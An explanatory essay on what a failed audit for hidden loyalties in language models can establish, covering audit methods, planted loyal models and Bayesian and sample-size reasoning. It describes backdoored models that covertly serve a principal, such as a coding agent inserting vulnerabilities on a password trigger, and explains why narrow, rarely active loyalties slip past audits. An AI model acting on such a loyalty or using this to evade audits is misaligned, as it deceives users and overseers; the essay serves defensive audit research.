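# What failure to detect a hidden loyalty in a language model can and cannot establish

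## What a hidden loyalty is and how auditors look for one

A hidden loyalty is a disposition in an AI model to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing that it is doing so. Many sources call it a "secret loyalty" and call the actor the principal. The principal could be a state, a company, a politician or an executive at the firm that built the model. The concern is mainly about large language models, which now write software, help with policy research and help develop their successors. Someone who secured the loyalty of a widely used model could therefore influence a great deal of work at once.

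Developers and independent researchers audit models for hidden behaviour of this sort. The result is fairly easy to interpret if an audit finds a loyalty, but harder if it reports none, because a negative result's meaning depends on what loyalties the model could have had and which of them the audit could have detected.

### The parts of a loyalty

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give a hypothetical example in which Chinese intelligence operatives flood public code repositories with poisoned examples in 2028. A coding agent (a model that writes software with little supervision) learns from these examples and then introduces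 exploitable bugs, but only into code with markers of American origin, such as naming styles specific to federal contractors.

The principal here is Chinese intelligence. The activation condition, meaning when the loyalty affects what the model does, is the presence of the American markers. The action is introducing bugs at a rate low enough to pass for the normal failings of AI-written code. The installation, or how the loyalty got into the model, is the poisoned training data. An insider could instead have fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) or edited its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves.

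A loyal model remains loyal even in conversations where it does nothing for its principal, which is why loyalty is defined as a disposition. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, express this in probabilities. For a principal A and an activation condition c, the probability of outputs that favour A rises above its baseline when c is present and stays at the baseline when c is absent. Lamerton and Roger had a baseline because they trained the loyalty into a public model themselves and could compare the model before and after. An auditor who receives a finished commercial model will often have no copy known to be clean and must build the comparison another way. One option is a matched control, which differs only in the feature under test, such as the same request with another politician's name in it.

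Hidden loyalties vary in when they activate and what they lead the model to do. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues treat these as two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) describes briefly. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to the model continuously assessing whatever context it is in. Breadth of action ranges from one act fixed in advance to acts that the model chooses using its own judgement.

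A coding agent with a narrow trigger and a fixed action might insert one particular vulnerability whenever it reads a certain variable name, and otherwise write clean code. Banerjee and Aarne mention such a passphrase as an option for operatives who fear that the American markers would trigger the model too often. A narrow trigger can also start open-ended action. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a password that makes a model pursue a hidden goal. An insider slips the password into a code base or a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), and copies of the model that have read it pass it on to other copies.

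An assistant that looked for an opening in every conversation to recommend the same company's cloud service would have broad activation but a fixed action. Forethought's example of a loyalty that is broad in both activation and action is a model that works all the time, without needing a password, to advance one person's interests and to spread the same loyalty to other powerful AI systems.

Many plausible cases fall between these extremes. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical model loyal to Kim Jong Un that is helpful and harmless on 99% of queries but nudges users toward Pyongyang's framing on the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. An auditor could raise those topics by accident, but each nudge might look like an ordinary difference of opinion. If a password triggers the loyalty instead, the model's behavior may be obvious,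 but only someone who has the password will see it.

### Backdoors, open bias and misalignment

A standard backdoor ties a trigger to a response the attacker chose at training time, so that string X produces output Y. Joe Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026) that with a secret loyalty, the attacker instead specifies a goal, and the model works out in each context what would serve it. Kwon doubts that backdoor detection methods such as Neural Cleanse carry over to this case. Neural Cleanse looks for backdoors in classifiers by computing the smallest change to an input that would produce each possible label, and an unusually small change suggests a trigger. Kwon's concern is that when a model's "trigger" is its own judgement that conditions are favourable, there may be no consistent link between input and output for such a method to find.

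The boundary between backdoors and loyalties is blurred, though. The coding agent with the secret variable name clearly has a backdoor, and it also has a loyalty if the vulnerability serves someone in particular. Lamerton and Roger therefore place backdoors, narrow loyalties and general loyalties on one spectrum.

An open political bias differs from a hidden loyalty because anyone who asks the model about politics can see it. Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic ideological bias, such as a lean toward the Chinese Communist Party, as the least concerning way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. A preference for some actor is not enough to make a loyalty either. Kwon discusses the Phantom Transfer experiment, in which a model came to favour the United Kingdom after training on text stripped of every overt British reference. That model names the UK when asked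 for its favourite country, which is very different from reasoning covertly about how to advance British interests. An allegiance that a developer writes into a model's published specification is not hidden, however objectionable it is. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such allegiances.

Misalignment is the general term for a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend, and those aims need not benefit anyone. In one experiment, described in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models began to endorse violence and to assert that AIs should enslave humans. No outside actor gains from that. A loyalty, however, has an identifiable beneficiary. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues think this helps defenders, because an auditor can ask whether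 a model favours a given government or its own developer, whereas there is no such list of questions for misalignment in general.

The definition, as Forethought reports it, also requires that someone caused the loyalty intentionally. That restriction is reasonable for studying attackers but awkward for interpreting audits, because an auditor can see what the model does, and perhaps what goes on inside it, but not the motive of whoever trained it. Favouritism can also arise without a plan. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues point to a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive queries (Grok 4, which looked up Elon Musk's), and its developer, xAI, called the behaviour unintended. Users who get slanted advice are no better off if nobody planned it, so it makes sense to count an undisclosed disposition to favour a principal as a hidden loyalty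 even when it is unintended. Origin still matters to an auditor, because an attacker can test a loyalty against known audits in advance, while an accidental one leaves no tampered data to find.

### Behaviour, internals and training data

A behavioural audit, or black-box audit, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The auditor supplies questions, system prompts, and whole staged conversations. The auditor can also use techniques such as prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. A person or another model then reads the transcripts for signs of a loyalty. Petri, an automated auditing tool, expands a seed instruction into a conversation of many turns and scores the result for concerning behaviour. Auditors' knowledge can vary widely. In Lamerton and Roger's tests, it ranges from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives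 to knowing both the principal and the activation condition.

Researchers also count success in different ways. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have an investigator model question the target until it has generated 25,000 tokens (word fragments) and then submit ten predictions about what the target is hiding. The audit succeeds if any prediction is right. Lamerton and Roger count a detection when the model admits or displays the loyalty in a single conversation. A 10% detection rate therefore means that one full investigation in ten named the behaviour in *AuditBench*, but that one conversation in ten revealed it in Lamerton and Roger's study. At the latter rate, an auditor who held thirty such conversations would probably have come across the behaviour.

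A white-box audit also uses the model's weights and its activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer while it processes a text. The auditor feeds in text, records the activations and uses a tool to make them readable. A sparse autoencoder decomposes them into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts; Sheshadri and colleagues ran one on 50 generic investigation prompts and took the top 50 features at each token. They also used activation oracles, which describe activations in ordinary language, and steering vectors, which alter the activations (toward honesty, for example) so that the auditor can compare the altered answer with the normal one. These tools yield only leads. If a feature concerns a certain government, the auditor still has to show that the model serves that government, because any model with information about it will represent it somehow.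 Kwon hopes that white-box methods could catch a model that considers acting for its principal and decides against it, which no transcript of its answers would show. However, if a password triggers the loyalty, those traces may appear only when the password is in the input, so the choice of texts also limits a white-box audit.

To inspect training data, an auditor takes the training corpus or a sample of it, preferably with records of where each part came from, and rates each document or lists the suspicious ones. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random transcripts from each of their training mixes, had a model rate every transcript from 1 to 5 for concern, and then checked how many of the highest-rated ones were poisoned. This kind of inspection provides only indirect evidence about the model. If someone trained on data outside the records or edited the weights, a clean inspection gives little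 assurance, which is why Forethought wants companies to track all training data in a tamper-proof way. Auditors can also combine methods. The alignment assessment in one Anthropic system card, a report published with a new model, includes both a training-data review and an automated behavioural audit.

### Planted loyalties

An auditor who finds nothing in a commercial model cannot tell from that alone whether the audit missed a loyalty or there was none to find. Researchers therefore test audits on models they have deliberately trained to have a loyalty. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. Because the researchers know the loyalty is there, the share of audits that find it estimates the audit's sensitivity, the probability that the audit reports a loyalty of that kind when one is present. Running the same audit on models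 without a planted loyalty gives the false alarm rate.

AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. The models often disclosed their hidden behaviour when Sheshadri and colleagues asked about it, which would have made the test unrealistically easy, so they trained the models further not to disclose it. Lamerton and Roger added counterexamples to their training data to keep the loyalty from appearing in similar cases. In these conversations, the model refuses to help because the politician is a different one or the activation condition is absent.

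Planted loyalties have other uses. Kwon wants researchers to study the internals of models that have them and learn what distinguishes a loyal model from a neutral one. Forethought proposes contests in which a red team installs a loyalty and a blue team tries to catch it, partly to improve defences early and partly to forecast when a catastrophic attack will become feasible. Researchers don't yet know how broad a planted loyalty can be, and Lamerton and Kwon set this question for the research fellows they mentor, according to MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*. Nobody can measure how well audits detect a very broad loyalty until someone builds one.

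### What "nothing found" may mean

Developers word reassuring results in several ways. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic calls the model its most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit, which is a claim about scores. In its risk report on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic makes a claim about the model itself: "We do not believe it has dangerous coherent goals". After testing its own models and OpenAI's in 2025, Anthropic wrote that "No model we tested was egregiously misaligned". None of these statements is specifically about loyalties, but developers could word a negative result on loyalties in any of these ways, and readers can easily mistake a modest claim for a sweeping one.

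The modest claim is that the auditors observed no loyal behaviour. It covers a finite set of transcripts and is true if whoever read them judged them correctly, but even that needs checking. Lamerton and Roger compared their model judge's labels with hand labels on 50 conversations and found 90% agreement. In all five disagreements, the judge had reported loyalty where there was none. If it had missed loyal behaviour instead, the errors would have weakened a negative result more.

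Claiming that a model has no loyalty of a specified kind requires an inference from the audit's transcripts to the model itself. The specified kind might be a loyalty to a named politician that leads the model to encourage political violence when a user voices extreme views. The inference then depends on an estimate of the audit's sensitivity, which is the probability that the audit would have caught such a loyalty if it were present. The specification must include the activation condition, because an audit could give good grounds for ruling out the loyalty just described but none for ruling out a version that only activates when the prompt contains a password.

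The claim that the model has no loyalty at all covers every principal, every activation condition and every action, including passwords that no auditor will guess and favours too small to stand out. Auditors cannot test every combination, and tests on models with planted loyalties measure an audit's sensitivity only to the kinds that researchers have thought of planting. Defending the claim also requires evidence from outside the audit, such as secure records of the model's training and assurance that nobody has swapped the weights since.

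## How much a negative result should change one's mind

How much a negative result should lower suspicion depends on how often the audit catches real loyalties and how often it raises false alarms. Bayes' theorem combines these two rates with a prior, the probability before the audit that the model has a hidden loyalty, to give the probability that it has one after the negative result.

### The probability that remains

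Suppose 2% of 10,000 models have a hidden loyalty, and an audit has a sensitivity of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The audit would miss 80 of the 200 models with a hidden loyalty and pass 9,310 of the 9,800 clean ones. A model that passed would therefore have an 80 in 9,390 chance of having a hidden loyalty, or about 0.85%, down from 2% before the audit.

Writing π for the prior, s for the sensitivity and f for the false alarm rate, the same calculation gives the probability of a loyalty after a negative result (the posterior):

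π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the probability that the model is loyal and the audit misses it. The denominator is the numerator plus the probability that the model is clean and the audit passes it. With the same prior and false alarm rate, a negative result from an audit with 10% sensitivity leaves a posterior of 1.9%, barely below the prior. With 95% sensitivity, the posterior falls to 0.11%.

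After a negative result, the odds that a model has a hidden loyalty are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio (1 − s)/(1 − f), where s is the test's sensitivity and f is its false positive rate. This ratio compares how often loyal models pass with how often clean models pass. With a false positive rate of 5%, it is about 0.95, 0.42 and 0.05 for sensitivities of 10%, 60% and 95%. A negative result is evidence of absence only when s exceeds f, because only then is the ratio below 1. If s equals f, the result isn't evidence either way, and if s is lower than f, it should make people more suspicious.

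Lamerton and Roger came across something like that last case. They gave the auditing tool Petri both the principal and the activation condition, and their smallest loyal model behaved loyally in 8 of 20 conversations. The same model without the loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20. If a single conversation counts as the audit, the likelihood ratio for a clean conversation, meaning one with no loyal-looking behavior, is 0.6/0.3, so it doubles the odds of a loyalty. With only 20 conversations for each model, the gap could easily be chance. But an auditor who never tries the audit on clean models can't know whether a negative result should raise or lower the odds of a loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger used fixed prompts and did not reveal the principal, they detected nothing in either the loyal models or the models without the loyalty training, so the likelihood ratio on those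 figures is 1.

A negative audit result rules out a hidden loyalty only if the audit's sensitivity is 100%, since otherwise the posterior stays above zero. A positive result isn't definitive either. In the example with 10,000 models, the audit raises 120 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so a model that fails the audit has only about a 20% chance of having a hidden loyalty. The textbook section *Limitations* also says that AI evaluations cannot conclusively prove that a behaviour is absent, but it says they can definitively confirm one, which does not hold for the audit in this example.

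In a comment on the philosopher Elliott Sober, Strevens (2008, *Objective Evidence and Absence*) points out that any experiment that could confirm a hypothesis must also be able to disconfirm it. Sober reads the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" charitably, to mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. That fairly describes a negative result from an audit with a sensitivity of 10%, but not one from an audit with a sensitivity of 95%.

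A clean audit cannot raise the overall probability of a loyalty as long as s exceeds f, even if a well-hidden loyalty would also produce a clean audit. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* makes a similar point about Earl Warren, who in 1942 treated the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans as a sign that a fifth column was biding its time. The essay answers that a fifth column might well delay its sabotage, but that no sabotage is still more likely if there is no fifth column. If the model does have a loyalty, though, a clean audit makes it more likely that the loyalty is well hidden.

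### When loyalties differ in how easy they are to catch

Suppose that among 10,000 models, 100 have a narrow hidden loyalty and 100 have a broad one. An audit catches 5% of the narrow loyalties and 90% of the broad ones, so it passes 95 models with a narrow loyalty and 10 with a broad one. If a model that passed does have a hidden loyalty, there is about a 90% chance that the loyalty is narrow.

Averaged over both kinds of loyalty, the audit's sensitivity is 47.5%. Someone who knew only this average would correctly calculate that a negative result lowers the probability of a loyalty from 2% to 1.1%. But the whole fall comes from broad loyalties, whose probability drops from 1% to 0.1%. The probability of a narrow loyalty stays at 1%, because this audit flags narrow loyalties no more often than it flags clean models. A reader who mainly worries about a password that makes a coding agent insert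 vulnerabilities therefore has no less reason to worry after the audit.

Another problem with the average is that it depends on which loyalties the evaluators happened to test. If they planted nine broad loyalties for every narrow one, they would expect the same audit to have an overall sensitivity of 81.5%. The average also makes repeating the audit look more useful than it is. Even if a second run's errors were independent of the first's, it would catch only about 13% of the loyalties the first run missed, since most of those are narrow.

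Veterinary epidemiologists have worked on a similar problem for about four decades, because countries that trade animals want to show that they are free of diseases nobody has found there. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual approach. Epidemiologists choose a low level of infection, called the "design prevalence", and calculate how likely surveillance would be to find at least one case at that level. This probability is the sensitivity of the surveillance, and it holds only for infections at least that common.

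Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, applied this approach to a fox tapeworm that can cause a fatal disease in people. They used a method from Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, to pool ten years of negative tests on foxes, raccoon dogs, pigs, wild boar and rodents. Assuming that the tapeworm, if present, would infect 1% of foxes, they estimated a 99% probability that Sweden was free of it at the end of 2009. The probability fell to 54% when they assumed that it would infect only 0.05% of foxes.

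Their article came out in February 2011. Sweden first detected the parasite that month, according to *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method*, a later article about testing fox faeces. *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* traces the discovery to a fox shot on the west coast in 2010. A nationwide survey then found 3 infected foxes among 2,985, or about 0.1%.

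The 99% figure did not apply to a parasite that rare, and Wahlström and colleagues had said that it might be present below the design prevalence. But a reader who remembered only "99% free" would have been badly misled. The tapeworm was also very unevenly spread. According to *Parasites in the changing world*, at most 1% of Swedish foxes carry it, yet in some places more than half of fox droppings contain eggs. A narrow loyalty could be similarly uneven, almost absent from a random sample of conversations but common in a few kinds of conversation. The method's results have held up better for Finland and mainland Norway. Wahlström and colleagues also found a high probability that both were free of the tapeworm, and *Parasites in the changing world* still describes them as free.

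Auditors could borrow a reporting practice from *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, a study of Danish dairy herds. It reports one probability that fewer than 0.2% of herds are infected and another, based on a design prevalence of 0.02%, that the country is free of the virus. An auditor could likewise report one posterior probability for broad loyalties and another for narrow ones. Someone still has to decide how narrow a loyalty is worth ruling out. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio in Nigeria, required a similar choice, with no firm evidence about what level of infection would sustain transmission. It used a low level because declaring polio eliminated too early would do serious harm.

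A negative result can be useful even if it barely lowers the posterior probability of a hidden loyalty. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer defends scientists who study the distant past and appeal to missing evidence even when they had little chance of finding any, on the grounds that the practice gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. An auditor could similarly investigate whether the prompts would have activated the loyalty if it existed. That may be a better use of time than debating small differences in the posterior.

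### The cost of avoiding false alarms

Many audits produce a score or a list of leads rather than a yes or no, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to report a loyalty. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but also lower sensitivity, because faint signs of real loyalties may fall below it.

To see how much, suppose an audit gives every model a suspicion score. Clean models score 0 on average and loyal ones 1.5, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With a prior of 2%, three possible thresholds give these results:

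| Threshold | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of a negative result | Probability of a loyalty after a negative result | Probability of a loyalty after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 20% | 74% | 0.32 | 0.65% | 7% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 44% | 0.59 | 1.2% | 15% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 20% | 0.80 | 1.6% | 29% |

A stricter threshold makes an alarm more credible but weakens the evidence from a pass. In this example, a developer who cuts the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, perhaps to save investigators' time, loses more than half of the audit's sensitivity. The lower false alarm rate does very little to make up for this, because even if sensitivity could stay at 60%, eliminating false alarms would only move the likelihood ratio for a negative result from 0.42 to 0.40.

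Veterinary epidemiologists usually avoid the trade-off by investigating every positive test until they confirm the infection or rule it out. They then treat the false alarm rate of the whole process as zero. Lamerton and Roger similarly read every conversation that their model judge flagged for the fixed-prompt techniques and discarded the false positives. This lets an auditor start with a low threshold and remove false positives later.

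Following up is harder for an auditor who, unlike Lamerton and Roger, doesn't know which loyalty to look for. If a commercial model's answer favors one government, there may be no decisive test of whether a hidden loyalty caused it. Meletis and colleagues warn that without confirmatory tests, it may be unreasonable to assume there are no false alarms. The auditor might also explain away a real loyalty, so the sensitivity in the formula has to be that of the whole process, including the follow-up.

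Meletis and colleagues describe choosing how sensitive surveillance should be by weighting the probability of each kind of error by the severity of its consequences. For a model that will write software for thousands of companies, missing a loyalty would probably do far more harm than a few weeks of unnecessary investigation. That is a reason to set a low threshold and set aside resources for investigating false alarms.

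### Where a prior could come from

The 2% prior in these examples is arbitrary. A doctor can often base a prior on how common a disease is among similar patients, but there is no base rate for hidden loyalties. The nearest thing to a known case in a deployed model is Grok 4's tendency to consult Elon Musk's views, which xAI, according to Forethought, attributed to the model's knowledge of its own origins. One ambiguous case is not enough to estimate a rate. Even a proper count of discovered loyalties would be too low, because the audits would have missed most of the narrow ones.

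Researchers who study animal disease face the same problem. Meletis and colleagues say it is almost impossible to estimate from data how likely an absent infection is to enter a country, because there are too few similar cases. They suggest the probability can be treated as a belief that may have a rational basis. Wahlström and colleagues derived such a probability from three others: that an infected dog enters Sweden in a given year, that it sheds eggs, and that the eggs start a lasting cycle of infection. Multiplying their most likely values (0.45, 0.6 and 0.5) gives 13.5% a year, which they suspected was too high.

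One could build a prior for loyalties in the same way, from the chances that somebody with access tries to install one, that training produces what they intended, and that the loyalty survives later training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every technical insider counts. If each of the 25 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having installed a loyalty in a particular model, the prior would be about 2.5%. At 1 in 10,000, it would be 0.25%. We can't determine which chance is closer to the truth from the number of principals.

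The essay is more helpful about how the prior should vary between models. It predicts that attackers will wait until AI systems can automate AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. If that is right, models built with heavy help from other models should have a higher prior, and suspicion of one model should extend to those it helped to train. The essay also predicts that loyalties will be uncorrelated across companies, so a clean audit of one company's model gives little reason to lower the prior for another's.

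A prior can also be qualitative. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, begins its evidence with "background expectations", which include experience with prior models and potential sources of misalignment. It covers misalignment in general, but the same approach would work for loyalties. Experience with earlier models should be weighed carefully, though, because much of it may consist of negative results. An audit that would miss a password-triggered loyalty in the current model would probably have missed one in its predecessors.

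Using a prior of 50% to express ignorance about a language model assumes that half of such models have a hidden loyalty, which isn't a neutral assumption. With that prior, a negative result from the audit with a sensitivity of 60% would still leave the probability of a hidden loyalty at about 30%. Wahlström and colleagues used a 50% prior for tapeworm infection in Sweden in 2000. Lowering it to 20% raised the probability that the country was free of the tapeworm that year from 53% to 82%, but made no difference by the end of 2009, after years of sensitive surveillance.

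The prior matters more when surveillance is less sensitive. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* uses 22 years of evidence to estimate the probability that koalas on an Australian island are free of a bacterium. At a design prevalence of 1%, that probability is 96.5% if the bacterium has a 1% chance of arriving each year, but only 38.9% if the chance is 20%. At a design prevalence of 5%, the same change lowers it only from 99.9% to 96.7%. In an audit, the prior matters most for the hidden loyalties the audit is worst at detecting, which are likely to be the narrow ones.

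### Whether to report a prior at all

Because any prior is shaky, an auditor might report only the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own prior. A developer has an interest in choosing a low one. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the likelihood ratio for a negative result is 0.42 whatever the prior, but priors of 0.2%, 2% and 20% lead to posteriors of 0.08%, 0.85% and 9.5%. Someone who reads only that a model has a 0.08% chance of having a hidden loyalty cannot tell how much of that reassurance comes from the audit and how much from the developer's choice of prior.

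Whoever decides whether to deploy the model needs to know roughly how likely a hidden loyalty is, and a likelihood ratio can't show that without a prior. If the report doesn't state a prior, readers will tend to assume one without noticing. A ratio of 0.05 means that the odds of a loyalty are a twentieth of what they were before the test, but readers can easily misread it as a 5% chance of a loyalty.

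A report that leaves out the prior probability of a loyalty still depends on other prior judgements. Strevens illustrates this with an expedition that fails to find a fossil of an intermediate species. The probability of that failure, if the species existed, depends on where the animals lived, how they might have fossilised and much else, and scientists must weight each possibility by how plausible they find it. An audit's overall sensitivity likewise depends on how common the auditor thinks each kind of loyalty is. Suppose two auditors agree that an audit catches 5% of narrow loyalties and 90% of broad ones. The auditor who thinks 80% of loyalties are narrow gets an overall sensitivity of 22% and a likelihood ratio of 0.82, while the one who thinks 20% are narrow gets 73% and 0.28.

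Strevens concludes that not finding a fossil is usually not objective evidence of absence. Scientists may all agree that it counts against the species having existed, but unless they agree on how much, they cannot decide whether the species never existed or they haven't looked hard enough. Auditors have an advantage over fossil hunters because they can plant loyalties in models and measure how sensitive their tests are to each kind. But those measurements can't establish how likely each kind was before the audit.

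The most useful report would give a likelihood ratio for each kind of loyalty, along with the sensitivity and false alarm rate behind it, and then calculate the posteriors for several stated priors. Readers who think these priors are too low could substitute their own. Readers concerned mainly with loyalties triggered by a password would often find a ratio close to 1.

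## Statistical power against a loyalty that rarely acts

When an auditor samples conversations and checks each one for loyal behaviour, the audit's sensitivity depends heavily on how often the loyalty acts. Let p be the activation rate, the share of conversations of a stated kind in which the loyal behaviour appears. The probability that it appears in none of n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. If the auditor recognises loyal behaviour whenever it occurs, the audit's sensitivity is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 100 conversations, sensitivity is 63% for a loyalty that acts in 1% of conversations, but only about 10% for one that acts in 0.1%.

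### What a clean run rules out

When an auditor detects nothing in n conversations, statisticians conventionally exclude any activation rate p at which that result would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting the probability of detecting nothing, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For example, zero detections in 30 completions rules out only activation rates above 9.5%.

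When p is small, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, where ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is about −3. Excluding a rate of p therefore takes about 3/p clean conversations.

| Activation rate | Clean conversations needed to exclude it | Chance that 10,000 conversations show nothing | Expected instances in 100 million conversations |
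|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | practically 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.005% | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 99% | 100 |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one audit in twenty would find nothing. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior, as it does for any negative result.

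The last row of the table shows how much larger deployment is than testing. An audit of 10,000 conversations would almost always miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about 100 times a day. That volume is not extreme, since people query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). Larger audits help only in proportion to their size. An audit of a million conversations would still have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

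Whether 100 instances a day matter depends on what the model does in them. A hundred slanted answers about Korean politics would hardly affect anyone's views, but inserting that many vulnerabilities into other people's software each day could be very valuable to an intelligence service, especially if the model chooses where to put them. An auditor therefore can't set one activation rate below which every kind of loyalty can be ignored.

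Published results often leave readers to work out the bound. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite a study that found no deliberate misgrading by one model in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result excludes rates above about 0.11%. They also quote a figure of 0.0% from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. Readers need to know how many samples a figure like that came from before they can turn it into a bound.

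If neither of two models fails a test, an auditor also learns little about which is safer. Reichherzer and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret tokens. They counted the code as a failure if it used a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. In a typical run of 2,000 attempts, neither the original model nor a version fine-tuned to write secure code failed. Both failure rates were therefore probably below 0.15%, but it took a few hundred thousand attempts to establish that the fine-tuned model failed less often. An auditor who compares a suspect model with a clean copy faces the same difficulty if the loyalty rarely acts.

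### When the auditor doesn't recognise a loyal act

The arithmetic so far assumes that someone notices every loyal act in the transcripts. If the person or model reading them recognises a loyal act with probability d, each conversation produces a detection with probability pd, and the chance of no detections becomes (1 − pd)^n. A run with no detections then puts an upper bound on pd, and the bound on p rises to about 3/(nd).

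If a judge recognises one in five of the bugs that a disloyal coding agent inserts, excluding an activation rate of 1% would take about 1,500 conversations instead of 299. If the bugs look exactly like ordinary mistakes, the judge might recognise almost none of them, and reading more transcripts would hardly help.

A clean run can't reveal d, so the auditor has to estimate it by giving the judge transcripts that contain known loyal acts and counting how many it catches. Those acts need to resemble the ones the auditor is worried about, since a judge that catches every endorsement of a politician might still miss every planted bug.

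### Loyalties that only tilt choices

Some loyalties may never produce an answer that reveals them. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain company's cloud service 52% of the time when a clean model would recommend it 50% of the time. No single recommendation is suspicious, so the auditor has to compare rates. The auditor can collect answers from the suspect model and from a clean copy, or from the same model with a matched control, and test whether the two groups (the arms of the test) differ.

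For two arms with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The expression in square brackets, divided by n, is the variance of the difference between the two observed rates. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that difference. An auditor who accepts a 5% false alarm rate reports a tilt only when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. For the test to have 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% probability of detecting the tilt, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, because a normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean only 20% of the time.

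With rates of 52% and 50%, the formula gives about 9,800 answers in each arm. At that size, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so the auditor reports observed differences above 1.4 points. The formula has the square of the difference between the rates in its denominator, so halving this difference roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. Distinguishing 51% from 50% takes about 39,000 answers in each arm, while distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 1,600.

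The test needs this many conversations mainly because clean models sometimes make the same choice. If they never did, and the auditor could recognise the behaviour on sight, 80 conversations would give 80% power to detect a loyalty that acted in 2% of them. A loyalty that tilts ordinary choices, such as which cloud provider to recommend, is therefore much harder to detect than one that makes a model do something conspicuous equally often. Such a tilt can still affect many people. If 1% of 100 million daily conversations asked for a cloud recommendation, a two-percentage-point tilt would change about 20,000 recommendations a day.

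A non-significant difference does not show that the rates are equal. If each arm had 9,800 answers and came out at exactly 50%, the 95% confidence interval would run from a tilt of 1.4 percentage points against the company to 1.4 in its favour. The auditor should report that interval, since a reader may care about tilts smaller than the test could detect.

Testing several principals also requires more data. An auditor who tests 25 of them, each at a 5% false alarm rate, should expect one or two false alarms from a clean model. Dividing the 5% among the 25 tests avoids this, but it raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.09 and roughly doubles the sample for each principal, to about 19,000 answers in each arm.

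### Conversations that share a seed prompt

Multiplying 1 − p by itself n times is valid only if the conversations are independent. Conversations that start from the same seed prompt usually aren't, because they share a topic, a setting and often a system prompt. If one of them lacks the conditions that trigger the loyalty, the others probably lack them too.

Suppose a loyalty can activate on only 1% of an auditor's possible seed prompts, and acts in 10% of the conversations that start from those prompts. Its overall activation rate is 0.1%. If the auditor runs 10,000 conversations from 10,000 different seeds, the chance of never seeing the loyalty act is about 0.005%. If the auditor instead runs 100 conversations from each of 100 seeds, the chance is 37%, because that is the chance that none of the 100 seeds can activate the loyalty.

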